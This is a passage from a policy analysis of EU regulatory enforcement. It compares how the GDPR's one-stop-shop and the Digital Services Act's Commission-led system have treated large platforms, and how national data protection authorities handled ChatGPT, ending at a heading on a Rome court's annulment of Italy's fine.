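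The evidence for leniency comes mostly from the Board's nine binding decisions, eight of them on Irish drafts. In noyb's case against Facebook, the Irish authority first proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. After the Board rejected the company's contract argument, the authority fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram together.

In *KI*, the campaign group noyb also accuses the Irish government of proposing, in a leaked paper from its 2026 presidency of the Council, that AI companies' pursuit of profit should take priority over fundamental rights. This accusation concerns ministers, who may not give the data protection authority instructions.

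The Irish authority answered the Board with a legal argument about its independence, which the General Court rejected. Its record also gives it a defence against its critics. It has imposed far more in fines than any other authority, and the government accused of underfunding it gave it the fastest staff growth in the EU. Luxembourg's authority fined one of the country's biggest employers, and the fine was then the largest under the GDPR.

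The eight-out-of-nine figure is also weaker evidence against the Irish regulator than it sounds, because Ireland leads most of the cases big enough to cause a dispute. Caution would produce the same pattern as favouritism, since a regulator that expects wealthy companies to contest every paragraph in court has reason to make only the findings it is sure of. The available evidence can't separate the two motives. The effect on people in other countries is similar either way, so some critics focus less on the Irish regulator's motives than on the system that gives it these cases.

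### Is the design itself deficient?

Gentile and Lynskey give the fullest version of this argument. They accept that some authorities are reluctant to enforce the GDPR, but they attribute this partly to how the regulation organises cross-border cases. They identify four flaws in that system.

- **Mixed procedure.** Each case combines EU and national rules, and key terms such as "draft decision" have no definition in the GDPR. The Board's guidelines fill some gaps but do not bind anyone.
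- **Unequal authorities.** The lead authority should be first among equals, but it has an outsized role and carries an outsized burden.
- **Unfair procedure.** Complainants lose procedural rights in the passage between two legal systems, including the right to an effective remedy.
- **National priorities.** The lead authority applies its own country's enforcement strategy to a case that affects people everywhere. Two people with the same complaint can then get different protection because of where the company is based, which conflicts with equality before the law.

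The one-stop-shop also removed an advantage of the directive's parallel proceedings. Under the directive, no authority had to compromise with the others or wait for a slow one.

Their 2022 article is partly out of date. The General Court has since confirmed that the Board can order a wider investigation, and the new procedural regulation deals with much of the first flaw and some of the third but barely touches the other two. The lead authority still runs the investigation and decides which cases deserve its time.

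The argument has two weaknesses. It concerns cross-border cases, so it can't explain why authorities differ so much on purely national complaints, which involve no lead authority. It also lacks good data. Michal Bobek, an adviser to the Court of Justice, warned in the Facebook Belgium case that any claim of ineffective enforcement should be "evidenced by facts and robust arguments". Gentile and Lynskey acknowledge that this is difficult without reliable comparative data, and they attribute the lack of data partly to the differences in procedure.

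### Does EU law require a central enforcer?

Some EU constitutional lawyers go further. They argue that the EU must take the largest cases away from national authorities, as a matter of law and not just of good policy. The argument has four steps:

1. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that an independent authority must control compliance with data protection rules. No other right in the Charter comes with a demand for its own authority.
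2. An authority that can't control powerful companies is therefore more than an administrative failure. People lose part of the right itself.
3. The EU has a duty to protect the right actively, so it must repair a system that fails to do so.
4. In cases that affect the whole EU, the one-stop-shop can't be repaired by harmonising procedure, because the trouble comes from leaving one country in charge. Only a central authority would be effective.

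They would leave ordinary cases with the national authorities. If a Hungarian pizzeria sends unwanted advertisements to former customers in Austria, the two countries' authorities can resolve the matter, and the customers can complain in German. A central authority would handle what they call cases of common European concern. It would identify these by considering the number of people and countries affected, the seriousness of the threat to people's rights, and the difficulty of the legal questions. noyb's complaint about Facebook's legal basis would meet all these criteria.

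The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Courts usually let legislators choose how to protect a right, and the EU has just chosen a different way. The first deadlines under the procedural regulation expire in 2028, so nobody can yet show that it has failed.

Opponents of a central enforcer also object to the idea itself, partly because of concerns about independence. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that data protection authorities must be completely independent, free even from indirect government supervision. The Commission would struggle to meet that standard because it proposes laws, negotiates with foreign governments and promotes European industry. The EU would have to create a new body or greatly enlarge the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that oversees the EU's own institutions.

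Another objection to centralising enforcement is distance. Under the one-stop-shop, people can complain in their own country and appeal there if their complaint is rejected. Advocates of centralisation answer that people could still file complaints at home. But the decision and any challenge to it would move to EU level, where courts can be slow, as WhatsApp's long challenge to the European Data Protection Board shows.

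The treaties limit enforcement by an EU body but do not forbid it. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the EU legislate on data protection and requires independent authorities, without specifying whether they should be national. But the EU may act only where states can't achieve the aim well enough alone. Since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has also restricted the transfer of broad discretion to bodies that the treaties did not create. It relaxed this restriction in 2014, when it upheld a financial agency's power to ban certain trades because the law defined that power closely.

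The proposal for a central authority is most vulnerable on jurisdiction. Its supporters would let the authority take any case in which it thinks EU-level action would better protect people's rights, which gives it very broad discretion over the extent of its own powers. A fixed threshold, such as a number of users, would be easier to defend in court, although it would miss some serious cases and catch some trivial ones. On the whole, the constitutional argument shows that legislators could lawfully create a central enforcer if they designed it carefully, but not that they must create one.

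### What the Commission can do about a state

Without a central enforcer, the Commission has to work through the member states, and its main tool is the infringement case. Its 2024 report lists four under the GDPR. Two concern the independence of Belgium's authority. The others, against Finland and Sweden, concern whether people have an effective remedy in court when the authority doesn't handle their complaint.

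All four concern the legal setting in which an authority works, because a government can change that. They leave out cases where an authority investigates too little or reads the law too narrowly, which a government has no power to correct.

The Commission also asks authorities for regular, strictly confidential reports on large cross-border investigations, covering the scope of each case, the main steps and their dates. The Commission can therefore see where a case has stalled, but complainants and the public can't, which removes much of the pressure the reports might create.

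### Would the Digital Omnibus settle the disputed concepts?

If diverging interpretations are a large part of the problem, the EU could try to write clearer definitions. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, one aim of the GDPR changes is to "harmonise, clarify and simplify certain rules".

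The most contested change concerned "personal data", the concept that determines whether the GDPR applies. The Commission wanted the law to say that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. If a hospital held a patient's name and a code but passed only the code to a laboratory, the code would be personal data for the hospital but often not for the laboratory. The Commission, supported by the Board, would set technical criteria in an implementing act, a binding rule that the Commission adopts itself.

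In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly urged legislators to reject the new definition of personal data, which they said went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They also opposed letting the Commission decide what no longer counts as personal data. But they welcomed changes that would make practice more uniform, including a common notion of scientific research and common templates for reporting data breaches.

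Member states largely sided with the authorities. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describe what it changed.

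| Issue | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on what each organisation can identify | Stays as it is |
| Pseudonymised data (names replaced by codes) | Commission sets criteria | Board gives guidance |
| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice made once, for example in the browser | Rules stay in the e-privacy directive, with more exceptions to consent |
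| Training AI on personal data | Legitimate interests named as a possible legal basis | Legitimate interests stay the basis, with a right to object |
| Reports of security incidents | One entry point for the EU | Entry points in each member state |

Two of these choices work against uniformity. The states preferred their own entry points for reporting security incidents to a single EU one for companies. The Commission had also wanted to move the rules on cookie consent into the GDPR, where the one-stop-shop would apply to them. Under the Council's version, they would remain in a directive and each country would keep enforcing them alone.

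The Council's draft would leave the legal basis for clinical trials about as unsettled as before. The Commission's draft stated that scientific research pursues a legitimate interest, which pointed companies towards one legal basis. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, says that research can serve the public interest, rest on national or EU law, or be necessary for legitimate interests. Three disagreeing authorities could each cite that sentence in support of their position.

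Better drafting might not have helped much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary critical of how broadly authorities read the GDPR, argues that they would also read new exemptions narrowly unless the institutions changed too. The commentary favours less regulation and groups that campaign for stricter enforcement want more, but the point about interpretation doesn't depend on which side is right. In the WhatsApp case, much of the dispute over shortened phone numbers was about whether the company could still link the codes to people. Regulators applying the Commission's definition would have had to answer the same question.

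The Omnibus is still far from becoming law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that a joint draft from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees would largely preserve the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. Parliament can't negotiate with the Council until it settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. The heads of government had asked for agreement before the end of 2026. Even after adoption, companies would have to wait for the Board's opinion on pseudonymisation. Under the June draft, that opinion would follow a public consultation, and each company would be responsible for proving that its own method works.

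## Has the Digital Services Act been enforced more evenly?

Some EU lawyers want a central enforcer for the largest data protection cases. The Digital Services Act already has one for the biggest online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission supervises, while national authorities supervise the rest. The EU adopted the act in October 2022, when the GDPR's one-stop-shop had been running, often slowly, for more than four years. Comparing these two systems for enforcing the same regulation gives better evidence about central enforcement than anything in the GDPR debate.

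### Who supervises whom

The act applies to companies that carry or host other people's online content, such as web hosts, marketplaces, social networks and search engines. They must, for example, let people report illegal content and explain to users why they removed a post. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the act. A company normally answers to the coordinator of the country where it has its main EU establishment.

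That rule comes from the e-commerce directive of 2000. Under its Article 3, each state supervised the online services established on its territory, and other states could restrict those services only in narrow cases. The country of establishment also largely determined which national law a company followed. Under the Digital Services Act, most of the rules are the same in every member state, so a company's choice of country now mainly affects who enforces them.

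The arrangement is different for the largest services. The Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly EU users, about a tenth of the population, as very large platforms. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they create for society, submit to independent audits, publish an archive of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. The Commission describes its powers over them as similar to its powers in antitrust cases.

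| Company | Duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 million users | All that apply to it | Coordinator of the country of establishment |
| Very large platform | Extra duties | Commission alone |
| Very large platform | Ordinary duties | Commission, or the coordinator if the Commission has not opened proceedings for the same infringement |

The social network X has its EU establishment in Ireland and answers to both the Commission and Ireland's coordinator, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán. In December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaching one ordinary duty, not to deceive users through design, and two extra duties. A month earlier, the Irish regulator had announced an investigation into how X handles users' appeals, which an ordinary duty also covers.

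A change in user numbers can move a company from one system to the other. The Commission designated the pornography site Stripchat in December 2023 and withdrew the designation in May 2025 because its audience had fallen below the threshold. Four months later the extra duties lapsed and Cyprus became responsible for Stripchat. The Commission had recently decided to sue Cyprus for not giving its coordinator enough powers.

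The German clothing retailer Zalando is fighting its designation in court. It reports 74.5 million monthly users for its whole retail business but only 26.8 million for other sellers' content, and the lower figure would put it under the German coordinator. Zalando lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and has appealed.

Someone in Slovenia can complain about a Dutch marketplace to the Slovenian coordinator, which can pass the complaint to its Dutch counterpart. If the Slovenian coordinator suspects a breach, it can formally ask the Dutch coordinator to investigate. The Dutch coordinator then has two months to send its assessment and explain what it plans to do. Lead authorities under the GDPR have never had such a deadline. If the Dutch coordinator doesn't reply, or the European Board for Digital Services disagrees with its reply, the board can refer the matter to the Commission,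 which can ask the Dutch coordinator to review its position. The board, made up of the national coordinators and chaired by the Commission, can't impose a decision on a national authority as the European Data Protection Board can.

### Thirteen late states

Even under a regulation, each country has to name the authority, give it powers and set the penalties. Member states had until 17 February 2024 to designate their coordinators, and the Commission sent formal warnings to 13 of the 27 for failing to designate or properly empower one.

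*European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states* (Lacourt, 2024) covers the April letters, and *Infringement proceedings against six EU member states* (Golunova, 2024) covers those of July. *Follow up on infringement proceedings against EU member states* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) covers the December round, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* covers the court referrals of May 2025. A "reasoned opinion" is the last formal warning before the Commission can take a member state to court.

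| Date | Step | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Letter of formal notice | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia |
| 25 July 2024 | Letter of formal notice | Belgium, Croatia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| 16 December 2024 | Letter of formal notice | Bulgaria |
| 16 December 2024 | Reasoned opinion | Belgium, Netherlands, Poland, Spain |
| 7 May 2025 | Reasoned opinion | Bulgaria |
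| 7 May 2025 | Decision to go to the Court of Justice | Cyprus, Czechia, Poland, Portugal, Spain |

The causes were mostly domestic. Belgium needed a cooperation agreement between its federal government and its language communities, and then parliament went on summer recess. The Netherlands had provisionally chosen its consumer and markets authority, but had not yet let it certify the bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms out of court.

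Estonia and Slovakia reacted quickly and had complied by July 2024, three months after their letters. Agence Europe's *European Commission takes five Member States to CJEU* describes the five states the Commission sued as the "last five", but Bulgaria received its final warning the same day, so the Commission was still pursuing at least six.

The Commission had also decided to sue five states over the 1995 data protection directive, about 14 months after the deadline. With the Digital Services Act, it took a little under 15 months. The result was still better, since five states were a smaller share of 27 members than of the earlier 15. Platforms in the late countries also had the same duties as platforms elsewhere, but users in Portugal and Spain had coordinators that couldn't properly enforce those duties.

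#### The case against Spain

According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-841/25* (2026), the Commission brought its action against Spain on 17 December 2025, 22 months after the deadline and seven months after announcing that it would. Spain had named a coordinator but had not given it the investigation and enforcement powers that Article 51 of the act requires, or adopted the penalty rules under Article 52. The Spanish authorities do not dispute this. The case still appears to be pending a year later.

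The Commission asked the Court only to declare that Spain had failed in its obligations and to make it pay the costs. It could not yet ask for a financial penalty because the act is a regulation. Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Commission can ask for a penalty in its first case against a state that has not notified its law implementing a directive. For a regulation, it must win one case before it can ask for a penalty in a second. On this narrow point, a state that is late in setting up enforcement faces less risk of an early penalty under a regulation than under a directive.

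#### Poland's two vetoes

Poland took longest to appoint a coordinator. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the government's first bill in January 2026, calling it "Orwellian" (Notes From Poland, *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"*, 2026). The government split the bill in two, and in September Nawrocki signed the part that makes the head of the Office of Electronic Communications the coordinator. It took effect on 6 November, almost 33 months late.

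Nawrocki vetoed the other part a week later. It would have let officials order the blocking of content that threatens people because of their race, nationality, religion or politics. It would also have let them immediately block content that incites suicide if the police or a prosecutor requested it. Nawrocki called this preventive censorship. InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026) reports his claim that the government had separated the parts that implement EU law from the parts that allow blocking, and then widened officials' powers late in the process.

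Notes From Poland sides with the government and concludes that Poland still hasn't fully implemented the act. The president's distinction has some merit, though. The act regulates the form of an order to remove illegal content but leaves national law to decide which authorities may issue one. In the Spanish case, the Commission complains about powers over companies and about penalties, not about the blocking of individual posts. Whether Poland now complies depends on the powers the September law gave the coordinator over companies.

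### How many coordinators are working?

Every member state now nominally has a coordinator, but it is harder to count how many of them work. Gazeta.pl's *Polska jedynym krajem w UE, w którym koordynator DSA nie ma uprawnień* reports that Poland's is the only one in the EU without the power to block illegal content, which would mean 26 of 27 coordinators work. That count is probably too high, because Spain admitted as recently as December 2025 that its coordinator lacked basic powers, though it may have fixed this since.

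The number was much lower on a narrower measure, whether a country had named a "trusted flagger". Coordinators can give this status to organisations that are good at spotting illegal content, and platforms must deal with their reports first. Agence Europe's *Trusted flaggers to regulate online content under DSA regulation still missing* reported that only 13 countries had named one by mid-2025. Some may have had no suitable applicants, but the number of countries without a flagger more than a year after the deadline suggests that many coordinators had barely started.

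Their caseloads are very unequal too, because companies cluster in a few countries. The European Commission's list of very large platforms, as updated on 6 November 2026, has 28 currently designated services, based in only six countries.

| Country | Very large services based there | Furthest step the Commission took against the state |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 17 | None |
| Netherlands | 6 | Reasoned opinion |
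| Czechia | 2 | Court referral |
| Cyprus | 1 | Court referral |
| Germany | 1 | None |
| Luxembourg | 1 | Letter of formal notice |

Four of the six host countries were late, and ten of the 28 services have their EU base in those four. Under a pure country-of-establishment rule, Czechia and Cyprus would have been solely responsible for Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos. The Commission opened proceedings against all three, and Stripchat, on 27 May 2025, less than three weeks after deciding to sue both states. This is the clearest case of central enforcement making up for a gap in national enforcement.

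In small countries, a coordinator mostly forwards complaints. AKOS, Slovenia's communications agency and coordinator, handled 32 complaints in 2025, or roughly 15 per million people. It judged that 11 of them probably concerned real infringements and sent those to Ireland and the Netherlands, so their outcome depends on the authorities there. Four others fell outside the act and went to other authorities.

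Germany's coordinator, part of the network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, can do little more about the largest platforms. The agency's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) describes a steady flow of complaints, mostly about platforms that gave poor reasons for restricting an account or for removing or keeping a post. Users tend to have such disputes with large social networks, nearly all of which have their EU base in Ireland.

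Ireland therefore has the same position under this act as under the GDPR, except that the Commission can take over a case. Coimisiún na Meán opened investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn in December 2025, after opening one into X. Its first announced formal investigations into very large platforms came about 21 months after the act applied in full.

A proper comparison of coordinators' staff and fines isn't possible yet. EDRi's *Digital Services Coordinators Database* has columns for the complaints each coordinator received, the investigations it opened and the decisions it took, but none for staff or penalties. *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), by MedDMO, a Mediterranean research network on disinformation, reports a survey of coordinators' resources and cooperation conducted in June and July 2026. The survey had answers from 14 of the 27 coordinators, and MedDMO describes it as exploratory.

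The Associated Press describes the Commission's fine on X as the first penalty under the EU's rules on online content. If that description also covers national penalties, no national coordinator had fined anyone in the act's first 21 months.

### The Commission's record

By early December 2026 the Commission had opened 16 formal proceedings against 12 companies, counting Facebook and Instagram together. It can close a case by accepting binding commitments, similar to a settlement, or by finding a breach and imposing a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Before finding a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, and the company can read the file and reply.

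The Commission had concluded six cases or parts of cases, and its list gives the date of each step.

| Service | Opened | Decided | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | August 2024 | Commitments | 3.5 |
| AliExpress (part) | March 2024 | June 2025 | Commitments | 15 |
| TikTok (advertising archive) | February 2024 | December 2025 | Commitments | 21.5 |
| X (part) | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million fine | 23.5 |
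| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million fine | 19 |
| AliExpress (rest) | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million fine | 28 |

The median is about 20 months. The three fines took between 19 and 28 months, which is faster than Ireland's WhatsApp and TikTok cases under the GDPR but much slower than France's 2019 fine on Google.

*Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) sets out the three grounds for the fine on X. X deceived users by selling the blue "verified" checkmark to anyone without a meaningful identity check. Its advertising archive left out key information, such as who had paid for an advertisement. X also failed to give researchers proper access to public data.

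The Temu and AliExpress cases concern online marketplaces. Temu based its risk assessment on general e-commerce information and did not examine whether its own recommendations spread illegal products, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). AliExpress failed to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods, and its fine was the largest under the act at the time, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026).

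A case continues after a fine because the company must also change its practices. The Commission accepted X's action plan on 15 July 2026, seven months after its fine, and Temu's on 26 October, five months after its fine. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) quotes the official reaction, which called X's plan an important step in the right direction. X is still asking the General Court to annul the fine.

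Closed cases flatter the averages, just as they do in the GDPR's complaint statistics. The Commission has yet to decide the rest of the case it opened against X in December 2023. Parts of the first TikTok case have been running since February 2024. Several cases had reached preliminary findings but no decision by early December 2026:

| Service | Subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Months |
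|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | 23.5 |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | Children's access to pornography | May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 |
| Facebook, Instagram | Children under 13 | May 2024 | April 2026 | 23.5 |
| Facebook, Instagram | Scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | 31 |

The Commission sent Meta its preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU saw billions of times, some with AI-generated versions of public figures recommending investments. Meta had named the risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but it had stayed largely the same.

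The Commission drew partly on complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators had passed on, so national authorities do contribute to central cases. The Polish government had asked the Commission directly at the end of August to fine Meta €250 million for failing to deal with fraudulent advertisements.

Since 2024 the Commission has sent Meta four sets of preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act and TikTok five, but neither company has paid a fine under the act. The act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, whereas the GDPR will have one for complaint cases from April 2027.

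### Is one enforcer more uniform than 27?

The Digital Services Act has been enforced more evenly across countries, almost by definition. X has one set of corrective measures for the whole EU, and users in Cyprus and Czechia have the same enforcer as users in Ireland, however weak their national coordinator is.

Uniform enforcement also requires treating similar conduct alike, and here the record is more mixed. On 5 December 2025 the Commission decided two cases involving defective advertising archives. It accepted TikTok's promises to repair its archive within 12 months, without a fine, but fined X partly for the same kind of breach.

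The difference in treatment is defensible. Any company can offer commitments before a final decision, and TikTok did. X's fine also covered two other breaches. An enforcer that never rewarded cooperation would probably get less of it. But two platforms with a similar fault still faced very different consequences on the same day, from the same authority, under the same article. The difference came from how the companies dealt with the Commission, not where their offices were.

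The sizes of the fines are hard to compare. They come to about €1 per monthly EU user for X, €2.70 for Temu and €5.30 for AliExpress, but the legal ceiling depends on turnover, not users. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission set X's fine by the gravity, duration and impact of the infringements. Three fines for different breaches are too few to show whether enforcement has been even or uneven.

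The courts have so far mostly backed the Commission. Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat each challenged their designation, and the General Court rejected all three claims. Amazon won a temporary delay in publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the delay. No court has yet ruled on a fine under the act, and X's case will be the first to test one.

### Which companies does it pursue?

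American officials have repeatedly accused the EU of using its digital laws against US companies. The Commission's list allows a rough check of this claim. Peers classifies nearly half of the designated companies as non-American. The table uses that classification, counts each company once even if it runs several services, and leaves out Stripchat, which is no longer designated.

| Home of the company | Designated | Faced formal proceedings | Total fines |
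|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 3 (Meta, Snap, X) | €120 million |
| China | 4 | 4 (AliExpress, Shein, Temu, TikTok) | €750 million |
| EU | 4 | 3 (Booking.com, XNXX, XVideos) | None |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Pornhub) | None |

Chinese companies have received 86% of the fines by value. The Commission has opened proceedings against all the Chinese companies on the list and a quarter of the 12 American ones. Three of the American companies (Reddit, Roblox and OpenAI, for ChatGPT as a search engine) joined the list only in August 2026, but excluding them raises the American share to just a third. These numbers are strong evidence against the claim that the Commission singles out American companies.

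The Commission's enforcement steps are weaker evidence that it chooses its targets neutrally. Google has five designated services, including the two with the most users, YouTube (417 million a month) and Google Search (364 million). It has received requests for information since 2023 but has faced no formal proceedings. Google may comply better, or the Commission may have judged cases against marketplaces full of illegal goods more urgent and easier to prove. The Commission may also have wanted to avoid another dispute with Washington. The steps taken so far are consistent with all of these explanations.

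### Slowness and pressure from Washington

Critics in Europe mostly complain that the Commission does too little. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the scandal over X's AI chatbot, Grok, as the decisive case. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Vergnolle argues that the act's duty to assess and reduce risks should have helped prevent this, and that if the Commission can't enforce the act here, it has little hope of enforcing it against more contested kinds of content.

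The Commission opened proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before adding the new functions. By 6 November, more than nine months later, the Commission's list showed no preliminary findings.

The Commission has shown it can act much faster. When it opened the case on TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, it announced the same day that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. The list shows no similar step over Grok. That investigation is unfinished, which doesn't mean it has failed. The Commission took almost seven months to issue its first preliminary findings against X in 2024, but that matter was simpler and less urgent than Grok.

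Some campaigners are more satisfied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published research on the Grok images, thinks the Commission's 2026 cases move away from box-ticking and towards the causes of harm, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. It also thinks the Commission has begun to demand risk assessments based on outside evidence. Most of those cases are still preliminary, so this judgement is more about the direction of enforcement than its results.

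The fine on X made the political pressure public. In December 2025, weeks after the decision, the US State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the act, and on four campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's case at the General Court. This was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

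The Commission rejects the accusation of bias. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that it was enforcing them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". The Commission has continued to open cases and fine companies since the visa bans, although both fines since then were against Chinese marketplaces.

The pressure may have slowed the Commission down, but three cases are too few to tell. The time between preliminary findings and fine was 17 months for X, 13 for AliExpress and 10 for Temu. X was the only American company of the three, and most of its wait fell after the change of government in Washington in January 2025. But X was also the first company fined under the act, so the Commission had good reason to prepare that decision with unusual care. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against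 X*, found the Commission's behaviour after the fine more telling, and argued that it was afraid to present the fine as a victory.

Central enforcement largely removes the worry that a host country will go easy on its own companies, but it raises the worry that trade policy will influence decisions. Commissioners are barred from taking instructions from governments, but the Commission decides whether to fine X and, unlike a national coordinator, also negotiates trade with the United States.

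One possible answer is to separate the two jobs. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Euronews, September 2026) reported a call for a dedicated European body. It would face the same treaty limits on delegated powers as a central data protection authority. It would also take years to set up, and the Commission would remain responsible for the cases against X, Meta and TikTok in the meantime.

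## Did national authorities treat AI chatbots alike under the GDPR?

OpenAI, an American company, had no recognised EU establishment when it launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It therefore had no lead authority, and every national authority could act against ChatGPT under the GDPR. Different national statutes could explain different results when six authorities examined Google's privacy policy in 2012, but not in this case.

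National authorities treated ChatGPT very differently under the GDPR. Italy's authority banned it for four weeks and later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine. Several other authorities opened investigations but published no decision. Once OpenAI had an Irish establishment, the case moved to Ireland's authority.

### Italy's four-week ban

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI explained its use of data poorly, lacked a legal basis for training its models on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy.

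The Garante then offered a way back. In a press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), it listed what OpenAI had to do, mostly by 30 April:

- Publish a clear notice that people could read before signing up.
- Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead.
- Let people correct or erase false statements about them, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
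- Let non-users object to the use of their data for training, and users too if OpenAI chose legitimate interests.
- Ask for users' ages at once, and by 30 September introduce a system to keep out children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent.
- Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

The demand about contracts followed a common European position. The European Data Protection Board had rejected a similar argument from Facebook four months earlier.

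OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the Garante's order. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the company had given more information to users and non-users across Europe, and in some cases outside it. The order thus improved ChatGPT for people whose own authorities had ordered nothing. But OpenAI extended the changes to other countries voluntarily, since an Italian order could not require it to.

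### Other authorities ask questions

Other authorities reacted within two weeks of the Italian ban, but none copied it. Inquirer's *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) reported that Germany's data protection commissioner had suggested Germany might follow Italy. Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023) reported that the authority in the German state of Hesse shared the Italian authority's concerns but warned against "hasty assessments".

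France's data protection authority opened a formal procedure after five complaints, and Spain's opened an inquiry (Khaleej Times, *EU privacy watchdog sets up ChatGPT task force*). Ireland's authority asked Italy's, the Garante, why it had banned ChatGPT (Silicon Republic, *EU creates privacy task force focused on ChatGPT*). Later that year, Poland's authority began investigating a complaint from security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about false biographical details that ChatGPT had produced.

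Spain's authority had also asked the Board to discuss ChatGPT, Gizmodo reported. On 13 April 2023 the Board set up a taskforce for the authorities to cooperate and exchange information about possible enforcement. The taskforce could not decide a case or stop a member from acting alone. Its members drew up a common questionnaire for OpenAI.

The taskforce took 13 months to publish the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The report contains only "preliminary views" because several national investigations were still open, as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes. Its clearest view was that warning users ChatGPT could be wrong was good for transparency but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

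The authorities do not seem to have disagreed much about the law. In public they mostly shared the Garante's concerns but differed over how urgent the case was and how much they needed to know before acting. Authorities that published nothing may have disagreed in private, though, so the apparent agreement is only moderately good evidence that they interpreted the law the same way.

### OpenAI's Irish establishment

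OpenAI registered an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT fault and six days before Italy banned the service. Ireland's data protection authority formally recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly 11 months later, and then became the lead authority. Italy's authority, the Garante, had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI 20 days earlier.

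Some of the other authorities with open cases sent their files to Dublin. The Garante forwarded only the parts of its file about breaches it thought were continuing, and kept the parts about breaches it thought had ended before 15 February 2024.

On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, which it announced on 20 December (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It found that OpenAI had:

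- failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis before it began training its models
- explained its use of data badly
- launched without a system for checking ages
- not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media.

A representative of another national authority said shortly afterwards that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would come out soon, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). By March 2026, neither that authority nor any other had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

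### Why a court in Rome annulled the fine

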